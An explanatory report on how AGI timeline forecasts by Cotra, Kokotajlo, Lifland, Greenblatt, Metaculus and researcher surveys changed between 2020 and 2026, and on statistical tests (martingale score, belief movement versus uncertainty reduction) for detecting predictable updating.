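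Whether a receding date is an error depends on what the forecaster said earlier. If she has learned nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived, her forecast now should be her old distribution with the past years removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 100%. For example, a forecaster who thought AGI equally likely in each of the next 40 years had a median of year 20. After ten years without AGI, her median should be year 25, which is 15 years away. If she still says 20 years, she needs evidence that AGI is harder than she thought. Forecasters also need such evidence to keep giving the same number of years if they expected the hazard (the chance of AGI in a given year if it hasn't arrived yet) to rise as computing power and research effort grow.

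The check can give surprising results when a distribution is lumpy. The five-year distribution in the first section had a median of 2040 and a 15% chance of AGI in 2030. If 2030 ends without AGI, an outcome the forecaster thought 85% likely, that 15% is ruled out and her median moves twenty years later, to 2060.

Repeating the same forecast also eventually counts against a forecaster. If her median is always N years away, she gives AGI a 50% chance of not arriving within N years, 25% within 2N years and 12.5% within 3N years. Someone who has said "twenty years" for sixty years has therefore seen an outcome to which she initially gave a 12.5% chance. This is only weak evidence against her forecasts. It would be a larger problem if she never considered a lower hazard rate, since sixty years without AGI should have made one more plausible.

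Forecasters can also keep AGI at a constant distance by dismissing progress. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes AI reaching milestones, often soon after someone predicted they would take a long time, while AGI still seems far off. This may not be a contradiction, because a milestone can turn out to need less general ability than people assumed. But a forecaster who counts every failure as evidence that AGI is distant and dismisses every success as irrelevant is making the same mistake as Spee's judges.

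### Changed definitions

Probabilities form a martingale only if they concern a fixed proposition, and published AGI forecasts often lack one. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of Kokotajlo's medians that combines several propositions. The November 2020 entry concerns a "point of no return", the November 2023 entry concerns AI able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and the latest entries concern AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2018 median of about 2070 is inferred from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Some of the movement between these entries may reflect the different questions.

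A forecast can also appear to move when people compare different summaries of it. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast. According to the group, the newspapers had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with the output of a new model at its default settings. Those settings used Lifland's parameters, although the newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo. The model had also calculated that output by setting every parameter to its median value, which can give a very different date from the median of many simulations.

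The wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecast. An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, yet Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey put AI that outperforms people at every task almost seventy years before the full automation of every occupation. They could not explain the gap. The form of the question also mattered when the definition stayed the same. Respondents who gave the probability for fixed years put the 50% point for the first milestone 34 years away, while those who gave the year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. A survey that switched from the first form to the second could halve its median wait without anyone changing their mind.

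### Changed panels

The people who contribute to a survey or a crowd forecast change too. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) found such changes in a long-running survey of economic forecasters. They warn that a series of combined forecasts mixes changes in people's expectations with changes in who takes part. They recommend following individuals or, if a combined figure is necessary, a subgroup whose members stay the same.

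*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) compares AI researchers' forecasts from two surveys. New respondents in 2019 put the 50% date at 2060, close to the 2058 date from the 2016 survey, but they answered an easier question. It asked about AI that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, while the 2016 question required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If the easier question led to earlier dates, the similar figures could hide a shift toward later ones.

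The researchers also put the original question again to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. The people who replied were also not quite typical. Only 14% of them had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates.

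Grace and colleagues found such a gap again in 2023, this time of 11 years. Their survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but they found that the expansion had no notable effect on opinion. The new venues are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the 13-year shift toward earlier dates between the two surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points to a newer panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly, so the results can show how each one updates.

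A version of this problem makes changes in online crowds' forecasts predictable. If many people predict 80% and events then make 10% the right answer, the early forecasters may not come back, while a few newcomers predict 10% each day. The combined figure then falls for weeks, although nobody has updated slowly. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes Alexander suggesting this as one explanation for the Kyiv forecast. Metaculus reduces the effect by giving recent predictions more weight, but Alexander doubted that this removed it entirely.

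### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasts, including those the AI Futures Project has made since August 2026, estimate when AGI would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed its development. Müller and Bostrom, and separately Grace and colleagues, similarly told survey respondents to assume no major disruption to science.

Such a forecast is a martingale only within the futures where the assumption holds. If the same news affects both AI progress and the chance of a slowdown, a coherent forecaster can expect her conditional forecast to drift. Suppose strong and weak progress over the next year are equally likely. Strong progress would frighten governments, making the chance of a slowdown 60%, compared with 20% after weak progress. If there is no slowdown, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 50% after strong progress and 20% after weak progress.

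Of 100 equally likely futures, 60 contain no slowdown. Progress is strong in 20 of these and weak in 40, and AGI arrives by 2035 in 10 of the 20 and 8 of the 40. Her forecast today, conditional on no slowdown, is therefore 18/60, or 30%. Next year it will be 50% if progress is strong and 20% if it is weak. Both are equally likely, so the average is 35%. She expects her forecast to rise by five points but should not raise it now, because strong progress occurs in only a third of the futures without a slowdown, compared with half of all futures.

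Her overall credence in AGI by 2035 behaves as the theorem requires. Assuming a slowdown would delay AGI past 2035, that credence is 18% today, and it would rise to 20% after strong progress or fall to 16% after weak progress. Strong progress would also raise her published conditional forecast from 30% to 50%, so a reader who mistook that forecast for her overall credence would think it had risen by 20 percentage points instead of 2.

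## How have AGI forecasts moved since 2020?

Most AGI forecasts that people have repeated since 2020 have moved to earlier dates, some by decades. The main exception was in 2025, when many forecasters moved their dates a few years later, before moving them earlier again in 2026.

The table gives median dates, except in the last row, and brackets mark where a definition or a group of contributors changed. Ajeya Cotra wrote an influential early forecast for Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. Ryan Greenblatt made Redwood Research's forecast of full research automation.

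| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecasts, by the date they were made | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI (lower bar in 2022) | 2020: about 2050; 2022: about 2040 | Automating AI research would be enough; fast progress |
| Metaculus users (changing group) | Weakly general AI | Early 2020: 2050; 2022: Oct 2042; 2023: Jan 2026; late 2024: Dec 2026; Oct 2025: Oct 2027; 2026: Sept 2027 | No collective reason |
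| Metaculus users (changing group) | General AI | Early 2025: Apr 2030; Aug 2025: July 2032; 2026: Nov 2030 | No collective reason |
| AI researchers in surveys (changing group) | Machines better than people at every task | 2022: 2060; 2023: 2047 | No collective reason |
| Kokotajlo | AGI (definition varies) | Early 2020: 2050; Nov 2020: 2030 ("point of no return"); Aug 2021: 2029; Dec 2022: 2027; Feb 2025: 2028; Nov 2025: 2030; Jan 2026: Dec 2030 | 2025: gaps between benchmarks and real work; slower events than in *AI 2027* |
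| Lifland | AGI (transformative AI in 2021) | 2021: 2060; July 2022: 2050; Jan 2024: 2038; Dec 2024: 2032; Apr 2025: 2031; July 2025: 2033; Nov 2025: 2035 | To Apr 2025: surprising benchmark results, new models of timelines; later: corrections to those models |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Jan 2026: late 2029; Apr 2026: mid 2028; Aug 2026: Nov 2027 (if nobody slows AI down) | Faster progress in coding |
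| Lifland | Automated Coder | Jan 2026: early 2032; Apr 2026: mid 2030; Aug 2026: Jan 2030 (if nobody slows AI down) | Faster progress in coding |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody slows AI down | Aug 2026: end of 2028; Nov 2026: 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Before Feb 2026: about 15%; Mar 2026: about 26% | Models beat his expectations twice in a row |

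### From mid-century to the 2030s

Cotra's 2020 forecast was about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Using the human brain as a guide, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford that much. The model's median was 2052, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the main timeline models. Cotra's own median was about 2050.

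In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, but she had also broadened her definition to include AI that could automate AI research, because she thought AI that could automate other work would soon follow. Some of the ten-year change therefore comes from the new definition.

Her whole distribution became earlier and narrower. Her 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by about 2032 and a 60% chance by about 2064. Her 2022 forecast moved those dates to about 2026 and 2050. The new numbers were rough. They put the probability at 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. A reader objected that the slow increase between 2026 and 2030 made little sense and suggested about 2028 as the date for the first 10%.

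The largest fall came on Metaculus, where the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020. To count, a single system has to do several things that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the math section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about two years later. Within roughly another year, it had fallen to January 2026.

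The median forecast had moved nearly 17 years earlier in about a year. Individual users explain their forecasts in the comments, but the crowd's median comes with no explanation. New users also kept joining, so some of the shift could reflect a change in who was forecasting.

AI researchers shortened their timelines later than Metaculus forecasters did, and by less. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but only between 2022 and 2023. The new date was still two decades after the Metaculus date, although the survey's milestone was also much harder.

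The AI Futures Project has the most detailed personal histories. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. However, the first figure is a guess based on his 40% credence in human-level AI by 2040, and the second is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. By December 2022 his median was 2027, and it stayed there for more than two years. GPT-4 came out during that time, so he did not shorten his timeline after every impressive model.

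Lifland fits it much better. Between 2021 and April 2025, he moved his median five times, always to an earlier date, from 2060 to 2031. The AI Futures Project published his explanations:

- In 2021, he deliberately leaned toward later dates, because he thought that people who work on AI and AI safety tend to have short timelines.
- In July 2022, he moved to 2050 after he and other forecasters "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of exam questions.
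- By January 2024, he was at 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suspects GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 update.
- In mid 2024, he moved to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines.
- In December 2024, he moved to 2032, after early versions of a timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI did better than he would have guessed on a test of research engineering.
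- In April 2025, he moved to 2031. Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding, but he put his own at 2030 in case the model was wrong, and added a year to reach AGI.

Some of these reasons are reconstructions from memory. Several also involve other people's opinions, so Lifland's forecast changes are not independent of his colleagues'. Kokotajlo later changed his forecast because of Lifland's arguments, and both have given weight to Greenblatt's.

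### Why dates moved later in 2025

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would reach the top scores on existing benchmarks and then added time for the gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. He suspected he found the argument convincing because of an apparent slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

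Another reason for later dates was that an expected jump in progress did not happen. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalled reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast and might, for example, produce models by August that succeed at eight-hour tasks half the time. Instead, time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Companies had greatly increased the scale of training, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

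Progress was faster than its historical rate during the same months in which many forecasters moved to later dates. They had already expected some acceleration, so seeing less of it than they expected was a reason to move later. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's update and moved his forecast to the end of 2029. In November, he said "around 2030", because events were going somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

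In July, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033, partly because he had corrected errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model. He also cited "downlift", a reference to a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By November, early results from the group's next model had led him to move his forecast to 2035.

The AI Futures Project released that model in December 2025. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could fully automate coding.

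Metaculus forecasts also moved later. The site's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), adds physical tasks such as assembling a model car. Its median forecast moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to July 2032 by August. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved from December 2026 to October 2027 over roughly the same year.

### The chart of repeat forecasters

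The LessWrong chart mentioned at the start of this report shows how widely these reversals were shared. Its maker noticed the changes at the AI Futures Project and checked whether other well-regarded forecasters had moved in the same way. The chart includes only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some range of uncertainty, and whose definition of AGI was close to AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

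Most forecasters moved toward earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu among the few exceptions. In 2025, those moving later included Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus crowd. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved earlier that year. Todd (2026) compared his forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that even they had been too slow. In early 2026 everyone, including the chart's maker, moved earlier again.

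The maker acknowledges that the definitions are only loosely comparable, ranging from a superhuman coder to the automation of 99% of remote work. Forecasters also gave different kinds of ranges, so the maker had to guess at comparable 80% intervals.

The chart also rounds every forecast to one of four dates: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. This hides smaller reversals. Lifland, for example, shortened his timeline in April 2025 and lengthened it in July, but the chart can show only a net change for the year. Because the chart includes only people who published more than one forecast, it leaves out anyone who made one and saw no reason to revise it. It is good evidence that prominent forecasters changed direction together, but little evidence of how many others kept their forecasts unchanged.

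### Earlier dates again in 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast how long METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model then could complete tasks that take people about five hours with a 50% success rate. Her median forecast was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after the previous leader.

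In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She did not take METR's 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long and its 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

Greenblatt changed his forecast the most in February. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had been better than he expected, but he thought one such surprise justified only a small update, since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 also exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

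These projects were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Redwood Research estimated that the time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times as long. An AI can write tests for this kind of project and then keep correcting its work until the tests pass. Most AI research isn't like this, and Greenblatt still found models' judgment poor and slow to improve.

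These surprises were why he nearly doubled his probability of full research automation by the end of 2028. The new figure, "a bit below 30%", is easy to misread because he was also switching to a weaker milestone, in which a company would be better off losing its human researchers than losing modern AI. He gave that milestone 30%. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, where losing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. His median for the weaker milestone was early 2031, about a year later than Cotra's for a comparable one.

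He called his guesses unstable, and in the week before publishing he had moved toward later dates simply from thinking more. He had expected time horizons on some tasks to start growing faster than exponentially at some point, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. He pointed out that even if this had happened exactly when he expected, his timeline would have become shorter, because he would have ruled out the slower possibilities.

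The AI Futures Project followed on April 2, when Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their Automated Coder medians earlier by about a year and a half. They moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by a similar amount. TED-AI is their term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project explained that METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend, and that the latest models had kept up with it. The forecasters had previously estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

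Kokotajlo made another change that depended more on judgment. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but after seeing Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year. The group also mentioned that sales of coding agents were growing rapidly, with Claude Code bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. They gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automation even sooner, but noted that many other researchers disagreed.

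Metaculus users also moved their forecasts earlier again. At some point after mid-May 2026, their median dates were September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for general AI. They gave a 50% chance to general AI arriving between March 2028 and October 2036. In early 2025, that range was October 2026 to April 2038. The start had moved later as time passed without AGI, and the end had moved earlier, so the crowd had become more certain about the date even though its median was seven months later than in early 2025.

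### A small change in August

The AI Futures Project described its August timelines as only slightly shorter than April's. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved roughly seven months earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland's moved about six months earlier, to January 2030. Their co-author Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. These dates assumed no deliberate slowdown, so they may not be fully comparable with April's.

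Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ranges differed more than their medians. Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on a date later than April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070.

The group had been unhappy with relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that the current uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity that doubles then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

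log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic employees, adjusted for an unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. A third method, based on company revenue, gave a date similar to the other two, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

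### METR's estimate and the November updates

On November 5, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR had access to extensive private data and measured progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

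Outsiders can't check much of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. METR's judgment still carries some weight, because its researchers saw the data and were willing to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

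Cotra explains that a doubling of progress matters so much to timelines because it requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten.

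This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. If the speed-up keeps causing further speed-ups, a simple extrapolation gives a date for superintelligence within a year.

Five days after METR's estimate, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Every forecaster now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They named METR's estimate as the largest single cause of the change, because it implied the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI to which their model had given a very low probability. That speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although Kokotajlo had said a year before that events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

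Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. In one, they ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date from those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth since then. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.

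Most of these methods point to 2027, but they aren't independent, because they draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or both. The first also depends on a small and unusual share of the model's runs. The group considered the news urgent and published before working out why its model had been wrong. Dates had moved later in the December 2025 model partly because it included smaller research speed-ups, and a large speed-up was now the main reason for moving them earlier.

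Others moved in the same direction. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy forecast based on years without AGI, called his update strong. AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected and was improving faster, so full automation looked closer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

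Mowshowitz put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed that timelines should be shorter, but thought that many people were making updates they should have made months earlier and that others were now updating too much.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's estimate that largely supported it, but later partly reversed course. His *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), published on November 22, argued that "people are updating too quickly". METR had found that faster growth in computing power for training was not a big part of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained some of it.

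Tadepalli also objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that this could happen soon, but they expect progress to slow afterwards because AI would still need data from fields where experience is slow to collect. METR's estimate gives them no reason to abandon that expectation, so it could justify a much earlier date for a Superhuman AI Researcher while leaving their date for TED-AI largely unchanged.

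## How can a record of forecasts be tested for predictable updating?

Critics of the November updates thought that some forecasters had reacted too late and others too strongly. Given enough forecasts, an analyst can tell these mistakes apart. Forecasters who react too little to news tend to keep moving in the same direction, because their earlier changes were too small. Forecasters who react too much tend to move back. The analyst can look for either pattern without knowing what the forecasters learned or how far it should have moved them.

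The tests all follow from the martingale property. Let p be a forecaster's credence now and q her credence after the next update. Let f be any number that the analyst can calculate from her forecasts so far, such as the size of her last change. If she is coherent, then

E[f × (q − p)] = 0

Her expected change is zero whatever has happened so far, so multiplying it by something already known still gives zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) explain in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that different choices of f give different tests. With f = 1, the equation requires her changes to average zero, so a steady drift in one direction would violate it, and other choices of f reveal other mistakes.

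### Does one revision predict the next?

Economists have tested forecasts for momentum since William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that successive revisions of an efficient forecast should be uncorrelated. The analyst pairs each change in a forecast with the change before it and fits the line

next change = a + b × last change + error

For coherent forecasts, b should be zero. If b is 0.1 and a is zero, a forecast that has just risen 10 points will rise another 1 point on average, which suggests sluggish updating. A negative b means changes tend to reverse.

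In *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a forecaster who writes as SimonM ran this kind of test on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. To check Alexander's worry that the Kyiv forecast had fallen too predictably, SimonM looked at whether one day's change in the Metaculus median predicted the next day's. Overall, a median that rose one day tended to fall the next, which is the opposite of momentum.

SimonM suspected that noise caused the reversals. Suppose the crowd's considered view stays at 40%, but a few careless forecasts push the median up to 43% for a day. The record then shows a 3-point rise and a 3-point fall, although there was no news. This should happen most on questions with few predictions, which were also the most likely to show reversals. The busiest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation that SimonM estimated from the chart at perhaps 0.1. There was no momentum across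 two days. SimonM was not fully convinced that the momentum existed, and even if it did, it was too small and brief to explain a two-week decline like the one in the Kyiv forecast.

The analyst has to decide how far apart the two changes should be. A comparison of daily changes would miss a forecaster who takes two months to absorb a report. Credences also move less when they are close to 0% or 100%, which can mislead a simple correlation test. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated coherent forecasters answering 100 questions, the simple test wrongly rejected coherence 67% of the time, although its threshold was set for a 5% rate. A more robust version avoided most of these false alarms but had little power. It detected forecasters who gave each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight only 14% of the time.

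### Does the credence itself predict the next change?

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and reacts too little to news. Her credence will tend to stay too close to 50%. When she is at 70%, the evidence might support 80%, so later news will probably push her higher. When she is at 30%, it will probably push her lower. To look for this pattern, the analyst fits the line

next change = a + b × present credence + error

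The paper that introduced the *Martingale Score* defines it as b. A score of 0.1 means that the average change in credences of 80% is 6 percentage points higher than the average change in credences of 20%. A negative score means that high credences tend to fall relative to low ones.

The paper applies the score to six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from an online debating forum, and predicted whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Another model read each step of their reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The researchers could then check whether that probability predicted how it would change by the next step.

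When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged about 0.04 per step for forecasts and 0.10 for contested opinions. Reasoning therefore tended to strengthen the view a model already held, and telling the models to think critically didn't reliably prevent this. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the 18 scores was statistically distinguishable from zero.

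On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also tended to be less accurate. At a score of 0.04, the accuracy predicted by the fitted line was slightly below that of answering 50% every time. Because of this correlation, the score is useful for questions that have not resolved, although a correlation across setups doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

Noise can also make this score negative when the underlying beliefs are coherent, because a credence that reads too high by accident will probably be followed by a lower reading. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in a study of five newer models choosing experiments. It still found negative scores, because the models overreacted to incoming results. This is compatible with the earlier study's positive scores, since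 that study mostly followed models reasoning over what they already had, while Akke and colleagues gave them new data. Independent noise can't explain the positive scores, because it would have pushed them down.

The score would not detect a bias that affects every credence equally. If a forecaster's credences tend to rise by 5 points wherever they start, the rise appears in a, and b stays at zero. Critics accuse AGI forecasters of a similar bias, so the score could show no bias even if the critics were right. To test their claim, an analyst should check whether the average change is zero.

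### Does belief movement match the fall in uncertainty?

Augenblick and Rabin built their own test on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something. They measure belief movement by the sum of the squared changes in her credence. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when she is certain. For a single update, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction simplifies to

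(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A coherent forecaster already knows p, and q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. This is true of every update. Adding the updates together gives the result for a whole record that starts at p₀ and ends at p_T:

expected movement = expected value of [p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

If she eventually learns the answer, her final uncertainty is zero, and her expected movement is simply p₀(1 − p₀).

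Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 10% chance and it turns out to be true. Her uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero, but her movement depends on the forecasts she makes between 10% and 100%.

| Path from 10% to 100% | Belief movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Ten-point steps | 9 × 0.1² = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Five-point steps | 18 × 0.05² = 0.045 | 0.09 |

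The jump contains nine times as much movement as uncertainty reduction, but it could still be the right response. If she was going to learn the answer all at once, she had a 10% chance of jumping to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to zero:

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

The climb in five-point steps contains only half as much movement as uncertainty reduction, but it could also be coherent. Suppose each update would either raise her credence by 5 points or drop it to zero. She had a 10% chance of climbing all the way. In the other 90% of cases, her movement would average 0.095, which brings the overall average to 0.09, the same as the uncertainty reduction. Someone who sees only the climb cannot tell whether she was coherent or sluggish, because movement has to equal uncertainty reduction only on average.

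A single record can still be strong evidence that a forecaster swings too much between opinions, if it contains enough movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07 before she learns the answer. Twenty-three swings of 30 points each would reach that level. There is no similar lower limit, since a coherent forecaster can move very little if the news arrives in small pieces that all point the same way. Low movement in one record therefore can't show that someone updates too slowly.

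Across many records, excess movement suggests that forecasters over-react or forget earlier evidence, while too little movement suggests that they under-react. In the simulation of forecasters who gave evidence 85% of its proper weight, this test detected the under-reaction 63% of the time with 100 questions, far more often than the test for momentum did.

The test can miss some predictable updating. The factor (2p − 1) is zero when p is 50%, so someone who moved from 50% to 75% on every question would pass, even though her average change isn't zero. The test also rarely detects a forecaster who starts with the wrong prior and updates correctly from there. In the simulations, forecasters who started at 60% when they should have started at 50% failed it 6% of the time with 100 questions, barely more often than coherent forecasters did. Checking for a nonzero average change detected them 52%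 of the time.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated and still fail a test for predictable updating. Suppose she bases each credence only on the latest piece of news. If she interprets each piece correctly, events she gives an 80% chance will happen 80% of the time, but her credences will keep moving without her becoming any more certain.

### What forecasting tournaments and markets show

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which 3,408 people made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 events between 2011 and 2014. Belief movement was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction, so the forecasters as a group moved their forecasts too much. Carelessly chosen numbers could explain this only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 points when the forecaster's real credence was 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin found implausible. People who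 moved too much in one half of the year also tended to do so in the other half. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the two halves was 0.71.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020) that the most accurate forecasters in this tournament made frequent, small updates, while less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. But splitting one large update into several small ones wouldn't make a forecast better. Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which left them with less to correct. A forecaster who spreads her response to decisive news over several weeks is updating too slowly.

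Betting prices came closer to the standard for coherent beliefs. In data on almost 300,000 sporting events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 5% too much movement, and about 1% after they removed very small trades. Ordinary people's expectations can be much further from the standard. In *How Much Can I Make?* (2025), Brown and Chan studied how people in a nationally representative survey changed their wage expectations. Movement was more than five times as large as uncertainty reduction, and simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the excess.

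### Over-reaction to weak news and under-reaction to strong news

Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people react too little to evidence, which seems to conflict with the excess movement in the tournament. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that the strength of the evidence explains much of the difference. People often know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far. If they treat all news as closer to average strength than it is, they will react too much to weak news and too little to strong news. Earlier experiments had mostly used strong evidence.

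In their first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated the chance that it came from each. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, and the researchers varied the size of the difference. People reacted to very weak evidence as if it were more than twice as informative as it was, and to very strong evidence as if it were about two-thirds as informative. At that rate, a card that should have moved someone from 50% to 95% would move them to only about 88%. People switched from over-reacting to under-reacting at cards that should have moved them to about 64%.

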